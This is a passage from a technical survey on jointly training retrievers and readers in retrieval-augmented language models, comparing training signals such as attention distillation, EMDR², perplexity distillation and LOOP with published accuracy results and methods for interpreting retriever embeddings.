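REALM and RAG evaluate each passage separately because their readers process one passage at a time. Many readers now process several passages together, so the retriever is effectively choosing a set. Averaging over all sets of 50 passages out of 21 million is computationally infeasible, so designers need a way to divide credit for the reader's output among individual passages. Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of doing this in *Atlas*. Atlas's reader encodes each passage separately with the question, then uses all the encoded passages to generate the answer.

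All four signals involve the retriever's probabilities over the top K passages:

$$p_{\text{ret}}(z_k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x,z_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(x,z_j)/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest scores.

Attention distillation uses the reader's attention, the internal weights with which it mixes information from its input as it writes. Each input token n has an attention weight $\alpha_n$ and a vector $v_n$ that the weight multiplies. A high weight on a tiny vector contributes almost nothing, so Izacard and colleagues multiplied the weight by the vector's length. They averaged $\alpha_n\lVert v_n\rVert$ over all of a passage's tokens and all the reader's attention layers, and turned the results into probabilities with softmax. Training then reduces the gap between these probabilities and the retriever's:

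$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{attn}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ret}})=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{\text{attn}}(z_k)\log\frac{p_{\text{attn}}(z_k)}{p_{\text{ret}}(z_k\mid x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same, so minimizing it trains the retriever to match the reader's attention. The correct answer influences the retriever only indirectly, through what the reader attends to while producing it, and attention may not reflect what a passage contributed.

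EMDR² comes from Sachan, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever for Open-Domain Question Answering*. Training the retriever means maximising

$$\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(y\mid z_k,x)\,p_{\text{ret}}(z_k\mid x)$$

This is REALM's objective restricted to the top K passages, and it gives the retriever the same kind of weights, but the reader is trained differently. Sachan and colleagues trained the reader on all 50 retrieved passages together, as in actual use, and ran it on single passages only to obtain p(y|z_k,x) for training the retriever. They blocked the gradient so that these single-passage runs did not change the reader. This saved computation and kept the reader from adapting to single-passage input, which it would never receive in actual use. But it also means that the retriever learns from a reader doing something it was not trained for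 at this stage.

If the EMDR² objective could be fully optimized for one question, the retriever would give all the probability to the single best passage. For the three passages in the table, its probabilities would become 0, 1 and 0.

Perplexity distillation starts from the same single-passage readings but sets a softer target:

$$p_k=\frac{p(y\mid z_k,x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}p(y\mid z_j,x)}$$

Training reduces the KL divergence between this target and the retriever's probabilities, so the retriever learns to match its probabilities to how helpful each passage is relative to the others. In the example, the target is 0.11 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.22 for C. This pushes C up slightly, from 0.20 towards 0.22, whereas REALM and EMDR² push it down. The difference arises because perplexity distillation ignores the retriever's current probabilities when it sets the target, so A's high probability no longer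 works in its favour.

*Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (Gong, Sun and Li, 2026) describes REPLUG (2024) as using much the same signal while keeping the reader fixed. This is possible because the signal requires only the reader's output probabilities.

Leave-one-out perplexity distillation, or LOOP, measures how much worse the prediction gets when one passage is missing. The reader processes the other K − 1 passages together, and the target is

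$$p_{\text{LOOP}}(z_k)=\frac{\exp\left(-\log p(y\mid \mathcal{D}_K\setminus\{z_k\},x)\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp\left(-\log p(y\mid \mathcal{D}_K\setminus\{z_i\},x)\right)}$$

where $\mathcal{D}_K\setminus\{z_k\}$ means all the retrieved passages except $z_k$. The retriever learns to imitate how much the reader would miss each passage. This costs more computation than perplexity distillation or EMDR², since every run involves nearly all the passages, but the reader works under almost the same conditions as in use.

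Scoring a passage on its own and scoring it by the effect of removing it can give opposite results. Two invented cases, each with passages A, B and C, illustrate this. In the first, the question needs one fact from A and another from B, and the reader's chance of answering correctly is 0.8 with both passages and 0.1 otherwise. In the second, A and B each contain the full answer, and the chance is 0.6 whenever at least one of them is present and 0.1 with C alone.

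| Case | Target for A, B, C in perplexity distillation | Target for A, B, C in LOOP |
|---|---|---|
| A and B help only together | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 |
| A and B each contain the answer | 0.46, 0.46, 0.08 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

Perplexity distillation and EMDR² miss passages that are useful only in combination, because both score each passage on its own. LOOP finds these passages by removing one at a time, but it gives no credit to duplicates, because removing one copy of the answer makes no difference while another remains. Both kinds of target are valid, but the first measures how much a passage helps by itself, while LOOP's measures how much it adds to the others.

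Izacard and colleagues note that in both perplexity distillation and LOOP, the probability the reader assigns to a long output may hardly depend on which passage it has, so the retriever's training targets are nearly uniform. A lower temperature can sharpen them.

The signals also work without questions and answers, because any task that splits a text into an input and an output is enough. Izacard and colleagues tried three such tasks for joint pre-training: predicting the second half of a stretch of text after retrieving with the first half, filling in short runs of hidden words, and writing a section of a Wikipedia article from its title.

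*Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Atlas experiments found no significant systematic differences between these training targets. That is a reason to choose the one that needs the least compute. A system's accuracy is therefore little help in identifying which target its retriever has learned, and finding out requires looking at the training code.

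### Getting a signal past the top-k cut

All the methods so far compute their signal from the retrieved passages. Suppose the store in the three-passage example also contains a passage D, which would raise the reader's chance of the right output to 0.95 but ranks just below the cut. The full sum over the store would give D a positive weight, but the truncated sum leaves it out, so its weight is zero. As Gong and colleagues put it, the gradient adjusts the weights of passages already selected and does not directly teach the retriever what to select. D can still rise if changes to the encoders happen to increase its score, but the training step is not designed to make that happen.

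Selection also provides no useful gradient. A small change in D's score has no effect until D overtakes the passage above it, and then the reader's input changes abruptly. Gradient-based training relies on how the result responds to small changes, and here the result nearly always stays the same.

*Stochastic RAG* (Zamani and Bendersky, 2024) addresses both problems by adding noise. Before each selection, it adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each passage's score, then takes the k passages with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing passages one at a time, in proportion to their probabilities, without putting any back. It lets the method try passages outside the usual top k. For example, if passages A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and k = 2, ranking alone would never select C, but about 49% of the noisy selections include it.

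The straight-through method provides a substitute for the missing gradient. The reader model receives a definite set of k passages, but when the training software works backwards from the result to the scores, it uses the softmax probabilities as though the selection had been gradual. The resulting gradient belongs to a slightly different computation from the one that produced the output.

Zamani and Bendersky's method can train on any measure of answer quality between 0 and 1, such as exact match or word overlap. They maximise the measure's expected value over a sample of possible outputs, and refresh the sample every 10,000 steps. In their experiments they used the KILT score, which counts an answer only if the top-ranked documents are the ones people marked as its source. Their training therefore used human judgements of relevance, which REALM's objective leaves out.

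Gong and colleagues derive the gradient for random selection directly. Let I be the selected set, π(I|x) its probability and L(I) the reader's loss, which is lower when the prediction is better. The gradient of the average loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I\sim\pi}\Big[\lambda\,\big(L(I)-b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(I\mid x)+\nabla L(I)\Big]$$

The term after the plus sign is the usual supervised gradient, which adjusts the weights of passages within the selected set. The term before it is a policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning. If a set leads to a lower loss than the baseline b, training makes the whole set more likely to be selected again, and otherwise less likely. The baseline is the average loss on the other examples in the batch, so a poor selection can beat it just because the question is easy. These errors average out over many samples, but they make individual training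 steps erratic.

The factor λ controls this trade-off. At λ = 1 the gradient is right on average but noisy, and at λ = 0 only the supervised part remains. The best values tended to be small. The clearest numbers come from a test outside retrieval, on language models whose layers send each token to 3 of 128 sub-networks. The best λ there gave a perplexity 2.0 points lower than λ = 0 and 7.0 points lower than λ = 1, so the gradient that is right on average produced a worse model than the supervised part alone.

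Gong and colleagues' retrieval test was narrower than their theory. BM25 picked 32 passages per question, and they trained only a reranker that chose among those passages. Both readers, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, were frozen. The hybrid gradient beat the alternatives, including REPLUG and a pure policy gradient, with 8, 16 and 32 candidates. But choosing from 32 passages is far easier than choosing from millions, and in their synthetic tests, selection got harder as the number of candidates grew.

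Cao and colleagues use sampling in a different way. During training, they add a second retriever that sees the correct answer as well as the question. It proposes passages, and an acceptance test decides which ones to keep. Each proposal z gets the value

$$w(z)=\frac{p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid z,x)}{q(z\mid x,y)}$$

where q is the helper retriever's probability. The system always accepts a proposal whose value is higher than that of the passage it currently holds. Otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the two values. Suppose the helper gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. B's value is 0.18/0.5 = 0.36 and C's is 0.04/0.3 = 0.13, so if the system holds B and the helper proposes C, the chance of a switch is about 37%. Cao and colleagues repeat this 50 times per example and then train the ordinary retriever, the helper and the reader as if the passages held along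 the way were labelled correct.

Over a long run, this process would hold A 18.5% of the time, B 66.7% and C 14.8%. Those are the passages' probabilities once the answer is known, so on average the ordinary retriever gets the same weights as in REALM (−0.315, +0.367 and −0.052). The pool of candidates is different, though, because it combines the ordinary retriever's top 10 passages with the helper's top 10. Passage D could get in because it matches the answer, even if a search using only the question would never have found it.

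Cao and colleagues argue that top-k sums, straight-through training and policy gradients all give gradients that are either wrong on average or very noisy. As evidence, they show that a related method's gradients spiked sharply during the first 4,000 steps, while their own method's stayed smooth. With Mistral-7B as the reader, their method was modestly more accurate than RAG's top-k sum, scoring 51.1% against 50.5% on Natural Questions and 75.2% against 72.8% on TriviaQA. The document encoder was frozen in these runs, as in RAG.

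Alternating optimisation assigns credit to whole lists of passages. *Direct Retrieval-augmented Optimization* (DRO; Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts with 20 passages from an existing retriever, ColBERTv2. A selector, a language model with 8 billion parameters, reads all 20 and writes the numbers of five in order. A separate reader of the same size answers from those five.

Training alternates between estimating which lists are useful and updating the models. In the estimation step, the selector draws 8 lists for a question, and each list gets a weight proportional to the reader's chance of producing the right answer from it. If three lists gave chances of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, their weights would be 0.11, 0.67 and 0.22. These are the same numbers as in perplexity distillation, but each weight now applies to a combination of passages, so two passages that help only together can be weighted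 highly as a pair. In the update step, the selector learns to write the highly weighted lists more often, and the reader learns to answer from them. Both models change here, unlike in Lawton and colleagues' two-phase fine-tuning.

Shi and colleagues note that the weight plays the same role as the reward in a policy gradient. They also give a proof that the probability of the right answer never falls from one round to the next. The proof assumes exact averages and complete maximisation in each round. In practice the method samples 8 of 1.86 million possible lists, so the guarantee applies to an idealised version of the procedure.

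DRO leaves its first-stage retriever, ColBERTv2, unchanged because Shi and colleagues consider frequent index updates hard to combine with established search systems. Gong and colleagues also left their first-stage retriever, BM25, unchanged. Both methods can teach a selector to choose well among the 20 or 32 passages it receives, but more training cannot recover a passage that the first stage leaves out.

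## How much does joint training gain over a fixed retriever?

In most published comparisons, joint training adds zero to a few percentage points of accuracy when the fixed retriever already suits the task. The gain can be much larger when the fixed retriever had not been trained on similar questions. Even then, training the retriever on labelled passages may achieve most of that gain without any feedback from the reader model.

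### Atlas, with the retriever frozen at two different stages

Izacard and colleagues tested this in 2022 on a version of Atlas with a 3-billion-parameter reader. During pre-training, the system filled in hidden words in Wikipedia text using 20 retrieved passages. It then learned from either 64 or 1,024 examples to answer questions from Natural Questions, check claims from FEVER, and continue conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia.

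The first experiment varied the pre-training. With 64 examples, the model whose retriever stayed fixed during pre-training averaged 42.2 over the three tasks, while the model pre-trained with perplexity distillation averaged 45.7. Atlas's other three training signals gave 43.0 to 43.7. With 1,024 examples, the gap disappeared, with the fixed retriever at 51.1, perplexity distillation at 51.0 and the others at 49.6 to 51.4.

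A model that had no retrieval during pre-training and first received passages during fine-tuning did far worse, scoring 30.0 and 34.9. Pre-training the reader with a fixed retriever therefore added 12 to 16 points, and training the retriever too added at most 3.5 more. Izacard and colleagues concluded that pre-training mainly benefits the reader, which learns to use and combine the retrieved passages. Joint training also reduced the error in predicting hidden words during pre-training, but not much of that improvement carried over to the three tasks. The error was 1.083 without retrieval, 0.823 with the fixed retriever and between 0.766 and 0.783 with the trained ones.

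The second experiment started from the perplexity-distillation model and varied only the fine-tuning. This time a frozen retriever did clearly worse, even with 1,024 examples. The two results are consistent because "fixed" meant different things in the two experiments. In the first, every model received query-side training during fine-tuning, including the one with the "fixed" retriever. In the second, the frozen retriever had already trained with the reader throughout pre-training.

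| Retriever during pre-training | Retriever during fine-tuning | Average, 64 examples | Average, 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Query encoder trained | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| Trained | Fixed | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| Trained | Query encoder trained | 45.7 | 51.0 |
| Trained | Both encoders trained | 44.1 | 51.7 |

A likely explanation is that restoring hidden words does not teach a retriever to handle questions. With 1,024 examples, freezing the retriever instead of training both encoders lowered scores by 9.0 points on Natural Questions, but by only 0.7 on the conversations and 0.4 on FEVER, whose claims are statements much like the sentences used in pre-training. A thousand questions seem to be enough to adapt the query encoder, whether or not it trained with the reader beforehand, but with only 64, joint pre-training still helps.

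Neither experiment tested a retriever that stayed fixed in both stages, so the total gain from joint training is unknown for Atlas. The 64-example scores also look noisy. The model that scored 45.7 appears to have the same set-up as one that scored 42.4 in a separate comparison of pre-training tasks. That 3.3-point difference is nearly as large as the 3.5-point gain, and it may come from which 64 examples each model got.

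The amount of extra computation is clearer. Izacard and colleagues estimate that rebuilding the index every 1,000 steps added about 30% to the computation needed for pre-training. Query-side training avoids the rebuilding, and with 64 examples it also scored higher than training both encoders, which they attribute to less overfitting.

### Starting from a good retriever

Atlas began with a retriever trained without labels. In *End-to-End Training of Neural Retrievers for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Sachan, Patwary and colleagues (2021) tested how much joint training adds when the retriever is already strong. They first improved DPR's method of training the retriever separately from the reader by making more passes through the data, rescaling scores, using misleading passages as wrong answers, and pretraining on the Inverse Cloze Task. On Natural Questions, these changes raised the share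 of questions with an answer in the top 20 passages from 76.4% to 81.8%. Training the retriever together with the reader then raised this to 84.0% at best, so better separate training contributed more than twice as much as joint training.

The gain from joint training depended on the objective. In one version, the reader processed each passage separately, as in REALM, and both encoders were trainable. In the other, the reader processed all the passages together, and the retriever's scores influenced its attention to each one. Only the query encoder was trainable in this version, because training the document encoder had not improved results in early trials. The figures below are for Natural Questions and a reader with 220 million parameters.

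| System | Answer in the top passage | Answer in the top 20 | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever before joint training | 48.4% | 81.8% | |
| Joint training, passages read separately | 56.8% | 84.0% | 45.9% |
| Joint training, passages read together | 51.1% | 81.8% | 49.2% |

The system with the better retriever gave fewer correct answers. Sachan and colleagues say this is because a reader combines information better when it receives all the passages together. Retrieval accuracy is therefore a poor proxy for answer accuracy when judging whether joint training was worthwhile.

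The closest comparison with a fixed retriever is Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which has the same kind of reader but leaves DPR unchanged. FiD answered 48.2% of Natural Questions correctly, 1.0 point less than the jointly trained system. With a 770-million-parameter reader, both scored 51.4%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the jointly trained system scored 0.2 points lower than FiD with the smaller reader and 0.7 points higher with the larger one. Joint training may not account for all of these small gains, since FiD used the original DPR and the jointly trained system started from the improved retriever.

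A larger reader can also make up for the lack of joint training. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models* (Levine, Dalmedigos and colleagues, 2022), a 17-billion-parameter reader with frozen weights answered 53.7% of Natural Questions correctly. EMDR², trained end to end, reached 52.5%, and a version of FiD whose retriever had learned from the reader's attention also reached 53.7%.

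The comparison was uneven because the frozen reader was about 77 times the size of EMDR²'s and 22 times the size of FiD's. Only the reader's own weights were frozen. Levine and colleagues trained input vectors that served as a prompt, used a retriever that had been fine-tuned on Natural Questions, and trained a reranker to choose which passages to include in the prompt. None of this required feedback from the reader to the retriever. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter reader, replacing DPR with a stronger retriever and adding the reranker raised accuracy from 46.6% to 50.8%. So a team can match the jointly trained systems of that period with separately built parts, but the experiment didn't test whether joint training would have improved the large system further.

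### Separate and joint training on the same systems

Lawton and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison by training the same systems in different ways. They paired two small retrievers, MiniLM (23 million parameters) and MPNet (109 million), with two readers, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and averaged the results over the four pairs. The retriever returned five passages from a store of 29.9 million Wikipedia passages. The questions came from HotPotQA and from PopQA, a set of short factual questions.

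For separate training, they trained the retriever on questions with labelled passages and the reader on passages that the original retriever had found, then combined the two only at test time. For joint training, they used RAG's two objectives, RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token. The last method, described earlier, trained the reader first and then the retriever. Accuracy below is exact match, the percentage of answers that match a reference answer word for word. Recall is the percentage of labelled passages among the five retrieved.

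| What was trained | HotPotQA accuracy | HotPotQA recall | PopQA accuracy | PopQA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3 | 19.1 | 12.6 | 17.4 |
| Retriever only, with labels | 11.1 | 21.4 | 18.2 | 30.8 |
| Reader only | 28.4 | 19.1 | 32.1 | 17.4 |
| Both, separately | 29.3 | 21.4 | 40.6 | 30.8 |
| Both, jointly (RAG-Sequence) | 29.1 | 24.0 | 41.4 | 32.8 |
| Both, jointly (RAG-Token) | 29.5 | 24.3 | 41.6 | 33.1 |
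| Both, in turn | 30.0 | 25.1 | 41.0 | 33.3 |

The gain from joint training depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with training only the reader and leaving the retriever fixed, RAG-Token gained 1.1 points on HotPotQA and 9.5 on PopQA. Compared with training the retriever and reader separately, it gained only 0.2 and 1.0 points, and RAG-Sequence lost 0.2 on HotPotQA. Separate training was therefore enough to gain 8.5 of the 9.5 points on PopQA. The original retriever lacked training on this kind of question, and labelled passages provided most of it.

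Joint training produced better retrievers. They found more of the labelled passages than retrievers trained on the labels, by about 3 points on HotPotQA and 2 on PopQA, even though joint training never used the labels. As in the 2021 experiments, better retrieval hardly improved the answers. Lawton and colleagues suspect that the label-trained retriever could have done better, because they trained it in batches of only 8 examples. The other passages in a batch serve as the wrong answers during this training, so a small batch makes the task too easy.

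The averages also include both gains and losses from joint training. On HotPotQA, RAG-Token beat separate training by 1.1 to 1.2 points with MPNet as the retriever, but lost by 0.5 to 1.1 with MiniLM. On PopQA, it gained 1.0 and 2.4 points with MiniLM and lost 0.6 with MPNet and Llama 3, so larger retrievers don't consistently benefit more. Differences of about a point are probably best treated as ties.

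Joint training may have been at a disadvantage because Lawton and colleagues did not tune its learning rates, which control the size of each training step. Trying nine rates for each of the two models takes 18 runs when they train separately or in turn. Trying every combination for joint training would have taken 81, so they reused the rates that had worked best for training in turn. All runs made a single pass through the data, and the systems had no reranker and searched only once per question.

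Joint training also took longer than separate training, at 8.0 hours compared with 3.2 on PopQA. Training the retriever on HotPotQA's labels took only 3.5 hours, because it does not involve the much larger reader. Lawton and colleagues recommend separate training wherever labels exist. Without labels, they recommend joint training if good learning rates are already known, and otherwise training the retriever and reader in turn.

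### Experiments from 2026

In most newer experiments, the retriever's share of the gain is also small. Song, Long and Chang (2026), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*, trained a reranker together with a Llama 3 8B reader and rewarded both when the output contained the right answer. They trained only on PopQA and tested on PopQA and four other question sets. On PopQA and three of the others, they measured how much the reranker and the reader each contributed.

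| Reranker and reader at test time | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both untrained | 65.8 | 63.2 | 75.0 | 49.7 |
| Only the reader trained, on its own | 66.5 | 63.4 | 76.3 | 51.5 |
| Jointly trained reranker, original reader | 66.3 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| Original reranker, jointly trained reader | 70.1 | 69.8 | 80.8 | 56.1 |
| Both jointly trained | 71.3 | 72.5 | 81.0 | 58.3 |

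("Untrained" means that Song and colleagues used the published models without further training.) Joint training beat training the reader alone by 4.7 to 9.1 points, a much larger advantage than Lawton and colleagues found. Most of this advantage came from the reader. The jointly trained reranker barely improved the original reader's results, while the jointly trained reader kept 71% to 96% of the total gain with the original reranker.

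It is less clear why training beside a changing reranker should produce a better reader. Song and colleagues suggest that the reader learns to rely less on the exact order of the passages. Shuffling the passages lowered its score on Natural Questions by only 0.4 points, compared with 3.0 for a reader trained by another method. The first-stage retriever stayed fixed throughout, so these results apply to choosing among passages it had already retrieved.

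In *LatentRAG*, Zheng and Worring (2026) replaced written search queries with vectors that a Qwen2.5-7B reader produces internally. They trained one version of the reader together with a small retriever called Jina. For the second version, they froze both Jina and a reader that had been trained with a different retriever, and trained only a small network connecting the two. Averaged over seven question sets, the first version scored 44.8% and the second 44.4%. This is limited evidence that joint training gains little, because even in the first version the retriever learned to imitate a frozen retriever's rankings and got no feedback on whether the answers were right.

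A frozen retriever can also do worse than no retriever. *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering* (2026) covers systems that answer questions from a network of linked facts. A first step selects part of the network, and a retriever then picks items from it for the reader. The top answer was correct 77.0% of the time with a learned retriever, 72.5% with no retriever, when the reader received the whole selection, and 68.4% with a frozen retriever. A poorly matched retriever can hurt because it may discard the answer and leave the reader with misleading material. However, the learned retriever trained on automatically generated labels, so its 8.6-point advantage over the frozen one shows the value of fitting a retriever to its task and can't be credited to joint training itself.

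### Weighing accuracy against inspectability

In Lawton and colleagues' results, training the retriever separately lowers accuracy by about one point or less compared with joint training, provided labelled passages are available. An inspector can also save and test the separately trained retriever without the reader model, though its embeddings are still unreadable.

Giving up feedback from the reader may hurt performance more when there are no labels. Query-side training is then a reasonable compromise. It gave Atlas most or all of the benefit of training both encoders, and the stored embeddings stayed the same. Song and colleagues' results suggest that a developer could also train the parts together and then use the reader with a standard reranker. They tried this with one reader and one reranker, so the developer would need to check that it works with others.

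The evidence covers a narrow range of systems and tasks. The jointly trained readers in these comparisons had at most about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models are thought to have. Almost all the tests used short factual questions, usually with Wikipedia as the store. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for History-Aware Dense Retriever in RAG* (2026) points to one reason for the lack of larger tests: joint training is expensive and often requires access to the internals of both models, which outside researchers don't have for closed commercial systems. Joint methods also exist for agentic search. *Agentic-R* (2026), for example, describes training a search agent and its retriever in alternation, with the retriever fixed while the agent trains. A better retriever might matter less to an agent because it can search again after a poor result, or more because it makes more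 searches that can go wrong. The single-search comparisons don't show which effect is larger.

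## What does a jointly trained retriever come to prefer, and can its choices be read?

A retriever that learns from the reader's success comes to prefer passages with high utility. Lawton and colleagues' results suggest that, on factual questions, these are often the passages a person would pick too. But where utility and relevance differ, a passage's topic may no longer explain why the retriever selected it.

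### Where relevance and utility part

*Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) gives two examples from Natural Questions, with Llama 3 8B as the reader. For the question of who sang "Buddy, Can You Spare a Dime?", the retriever returned a passage about the song's writers, its place in a 1932 revue and the attempts to ban it from the radio. The passage names no singer, but the reader correctly answered "Bing Crosby", probably from its weights. The other question asks when *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* was made. The retrieved passage lists the radio series' awards, including one from 1978. That year is a correct answer, but the reader only repeated the passage's title.

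The usual test of a retriever checks whether the correct answer appears in the passage. The reader answered incorrectly with the *Hitchhiker's Guide* passage, which passes this test, and correctly with the song passage, which fails it. Zhou and Chen also asked GPT-4, which judged that neither passage addresses the question it was retrieved for.

Joint training would raise the song passage's score if the reader did better with it than with the alternatives, and lower the *Hitchhiker's Guide* passage's score if the reader did worse with it. Over many such examples, a retriever might learn that a passage that only names the topic is enough when the reader can produce the fact without help, or that a passage full of competing dates tends to produce wrong answers.

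### R3, which trains on right and wrong answers

Zhou and Chen's method, R3, labels passages by whether the reader answers correctly with them. It trains only the retriever and keeps the reader's weights fixed. They described an earlier version in *OpenRAG* (2025).

Before training, the original retriever finds 100 passages for each training question. The reader answers the question once with each passage. A passage is labeled positive if the output contains the correct answer and negative if it doesn't. Zhou and Chen drop any question for which all 100 passages get the same label. This removes questions that the reader can answer with any of the passages, so the retriever gets less credit for answers the reader can produce without its help.

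R3 labels each new passage using the probability that the reader assigns to the correct answer, because generating a full answer for every passage during training would be slow. A new passage is positive if this probability is higher than for every passage that failed earlier, and negative if it is lower than for every passage that succeeded. Suppose the reader succeeded with two passages, at probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20, and failed with two others, at 0.35 and 0.05. A new passage is then positive above 0.35, negative below 0.20, and gets no label in between.

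In the first half of training, the retriever learns from the original 100 passages. In the second half, it searches with its current parameters, which is practical because R3's index contains no trained parameters. The system goes down the new top 20 to find the first negative passage. Training lowers that passage's score and raises the score of a randomly chosen positive one.

For true-or-false claims and multiple-choice questions, a passage is positive if the reader gives the correct option a higher probability than the others. In one printed example from PubHealth, a set of health claims, the true claim is that a vaccine for breast and ovarian cancer has potential, and the passage describes a vaccine trial for prostate cancer. The reader gave "true" a probability of 0.116 and "false" 0.109, so the passage counts as positive by a margin of 0.007. Labels like this probably depend a good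 deal on chance.

### What R3 found

Zhou and Chen first compared ready-made retrievers, giving the reader only the top passage. On Natural Questions, that passage contained the answer 58.0% of the time with a retriever called E5 and 49.5% with SiDR, the retriever that R3 builds on, which had been trained on that question set. The reader answered 43.2% of questions correctly with E5 and 42.7% with SiDR. On TriviaQA, E5 again found the answer more often, 58.7% against 56.9% for a SiDR trained on trivia questions, but the reader gave slightly fewer correct answers with it, 63.2% against 63.6%. On both sets, retrievers that found the answer more often usually led to more correct answers, but large gains in retrieval came with only small gains in accuracy. On PubHealth and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the choice of retriever changed accuracy by less than 4 points, which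 is too little to rank the retrievers with much confidence.

The retrievers also succeeded on different questions. The best single retriever on Natural Questions, E5, reached about 43%, but for 77% of the questions at least one retriever found a passage that led to a correct answer. Zhou and Chen take this as a sign of how much retrieval could improve. The 77% is a generous upper bound, because picking the right retriever for each question requires knowing the answer, and because they combined eight retrievers, which gave the reader eight chances to answer correctly. On PubHealth, where random guessing is right half the time, the same calculation gives 92%.

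Comparing two of their totals is more informative about utility. At least one retriever's top passage contained the answer for only 65.9% of the questions. So at least 11.7% of the questions had a passage that led to a correct answer though no top passage contained the answer. The reader must have used its weights or indirect clues for these.

Training with R3 raised accuracy over the original retriever by an average of 5.2 percentage points across five question sets, with one passage per question. *OpenRAG* had reported a gain of 4.0%. The gain on Natural Questions is uncertain because the main results show a rise from 42.2% to 47.8%, while an appendix shows a rise from 42.7% to 44.1% for what seems to be the same starting retriever.

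The appendix also shows how the retriever's preferences moved:

| Retriever before R3, and questions | Answer in top passage, before → after | Correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SiDR trained on MS MARCO, Natural Questions | 39.1 → 40.8 | 34.4 → 39.8 |
| SiDR trained on MS MARCO, TriviaQA | 56.1 → 53.9 | 62.0 → 65.8 |
| SiDR trained on Natural Questions, same set | 49.5 → 47.1 | 42.7 → 44.1 |

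In two of the three cases, the reader's answers improved even though the retriever got worse at finding the answer. This is the most direct evidence that training on the reader's success shifts a retriever from favouring relevant passages towards favouring useful ones. But the shift is small, and nobody asked people to judge the new passages, which may still be relevant without containing the exact answer string.

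Some of what the retriever learned applied only to the reader it trained with. On PubHealth, accuracy with that reader, Llama 3 8B, rose steadily from 65.7% to 69.5%. Zhou and Chen also gave the retrieved passages to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a version of the same model with further training. Its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 67.1% in the first quarter of training and then fell to 65.2%. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 50.4% and then fell to 46.7%. On Natural Questions, by contrast, three other readers kept gains of 2.2 to 3.6 points. Which passages help seems to depend more on the reader for health claims than for simple factual questions. Zhou and Chen count this specialisation as a strength of the method. It also makes inspection harder, because a person can judge a passage's relevance by reading it but must run Llama 3 8B to learn whether the passage suits that model.

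### Fifty exam questions from Atlas

Izacard and colleagues read the passages that Atlas retrieved for 50 MMLU questions it answered correctly. MMLU is a multiple-choice test drawn from exams in 57 subjects.

| What the retrieved passages contained | Share of the 50 questions |
|---|---|
| Everything needed for the answer, plainly stated | 26% |
| Background that would help a non-expert | 44% |
| Nothing that obviously made the question easier | 28% |
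| The question itself, with its answer | 2% |

Izacard and colleagues did not inspect a fixed retriever in the same way, so the 28% does not show that joint training taught the retriever to make choices people can't understand. A fixed retriever might have returned just as many unhelpful passages, or more. The reader could also have answered some of these questions from its weights or by guessing among the options. The 28% is only 14 of 50 questions, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 42%. The sample also leaves out the questions Atlas got wrong, where misleading passages would be most likely to appear.

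Izacard and colleagues present the ability to read retrieved passages as an advantage of models like Atlas, and their other checks support this. Wikipedia made up about 10% of the store but supplied about 15% of the passages Atlas retrieved, with 73% for abstract algebra and 3% for the subject "moral scenarios". They also searched for passages that nearly repeated a test question and estimated that 2.8% of the questions had leaked into the web text. When they removed the suspect passages and ran the reader again, accuracy fell from 56.4% to 55.8%. Leaked questions would be much harder to find and remove from a model's weights.

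Accuracy also rose with how often the correct option appeared in the passages, from 55% when it never appeared to 77% when it appeared more than 15 times. This is consistent with the reader using the passages, although answers that appear often on the web may be easier. None of these checks explains why the retriever ranked one passage above another. Researchers have developed several ways to interpret the embeddings for that purpose.

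### Translating an embedding into words

DPR's encoders started from BERT, which learned by predicting hidden words. BERT's final component, its prediction head, turns the network's internal state at a gap into a probability for each word in the vocabulary. DPR's training left this head aside. Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, fed DPR's finished embeddings into it anyway:

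$$P(i)=\frac{e^{v_i^\top g(e)}}{\sum_j e^{v_j^\top g(e)}}$$

Here *e* is the embedding, *g* is a transformation inside the head, and $v_i$ is BERT's vector for word *i*. This projection gives a ranked list of words for every question and passage, without further training.

The lists are readable. For a question about how many judges serve on the Supreme Court, the top words include "justices" and "nine", neither of which is in the question. For a question about the record label associated with southern soul, they include "motown", the expected answer. Words shared by the question and its correct passage rank especially high. Of these shared words, 63% were among the question's top 20 and 53% among the passage's, compared with 16% and 8% in BERT before DPR's training. Retrieval training therefore seems to have made DPR give more weight to matching words, even though it ranks passages by their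 embeddings.

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different method, dividing a retriever's score among the words of the text. Most of the score came from nouns that carry content and little from prepositions and connecting words, much as in keyword matching. These shares depend on the neutral text used for comparison, so two inspectors who choose different neutral texts could explain the same score differently. The shares were more useful when the neutral text consisted of markers for unknown words rather than blank padding.

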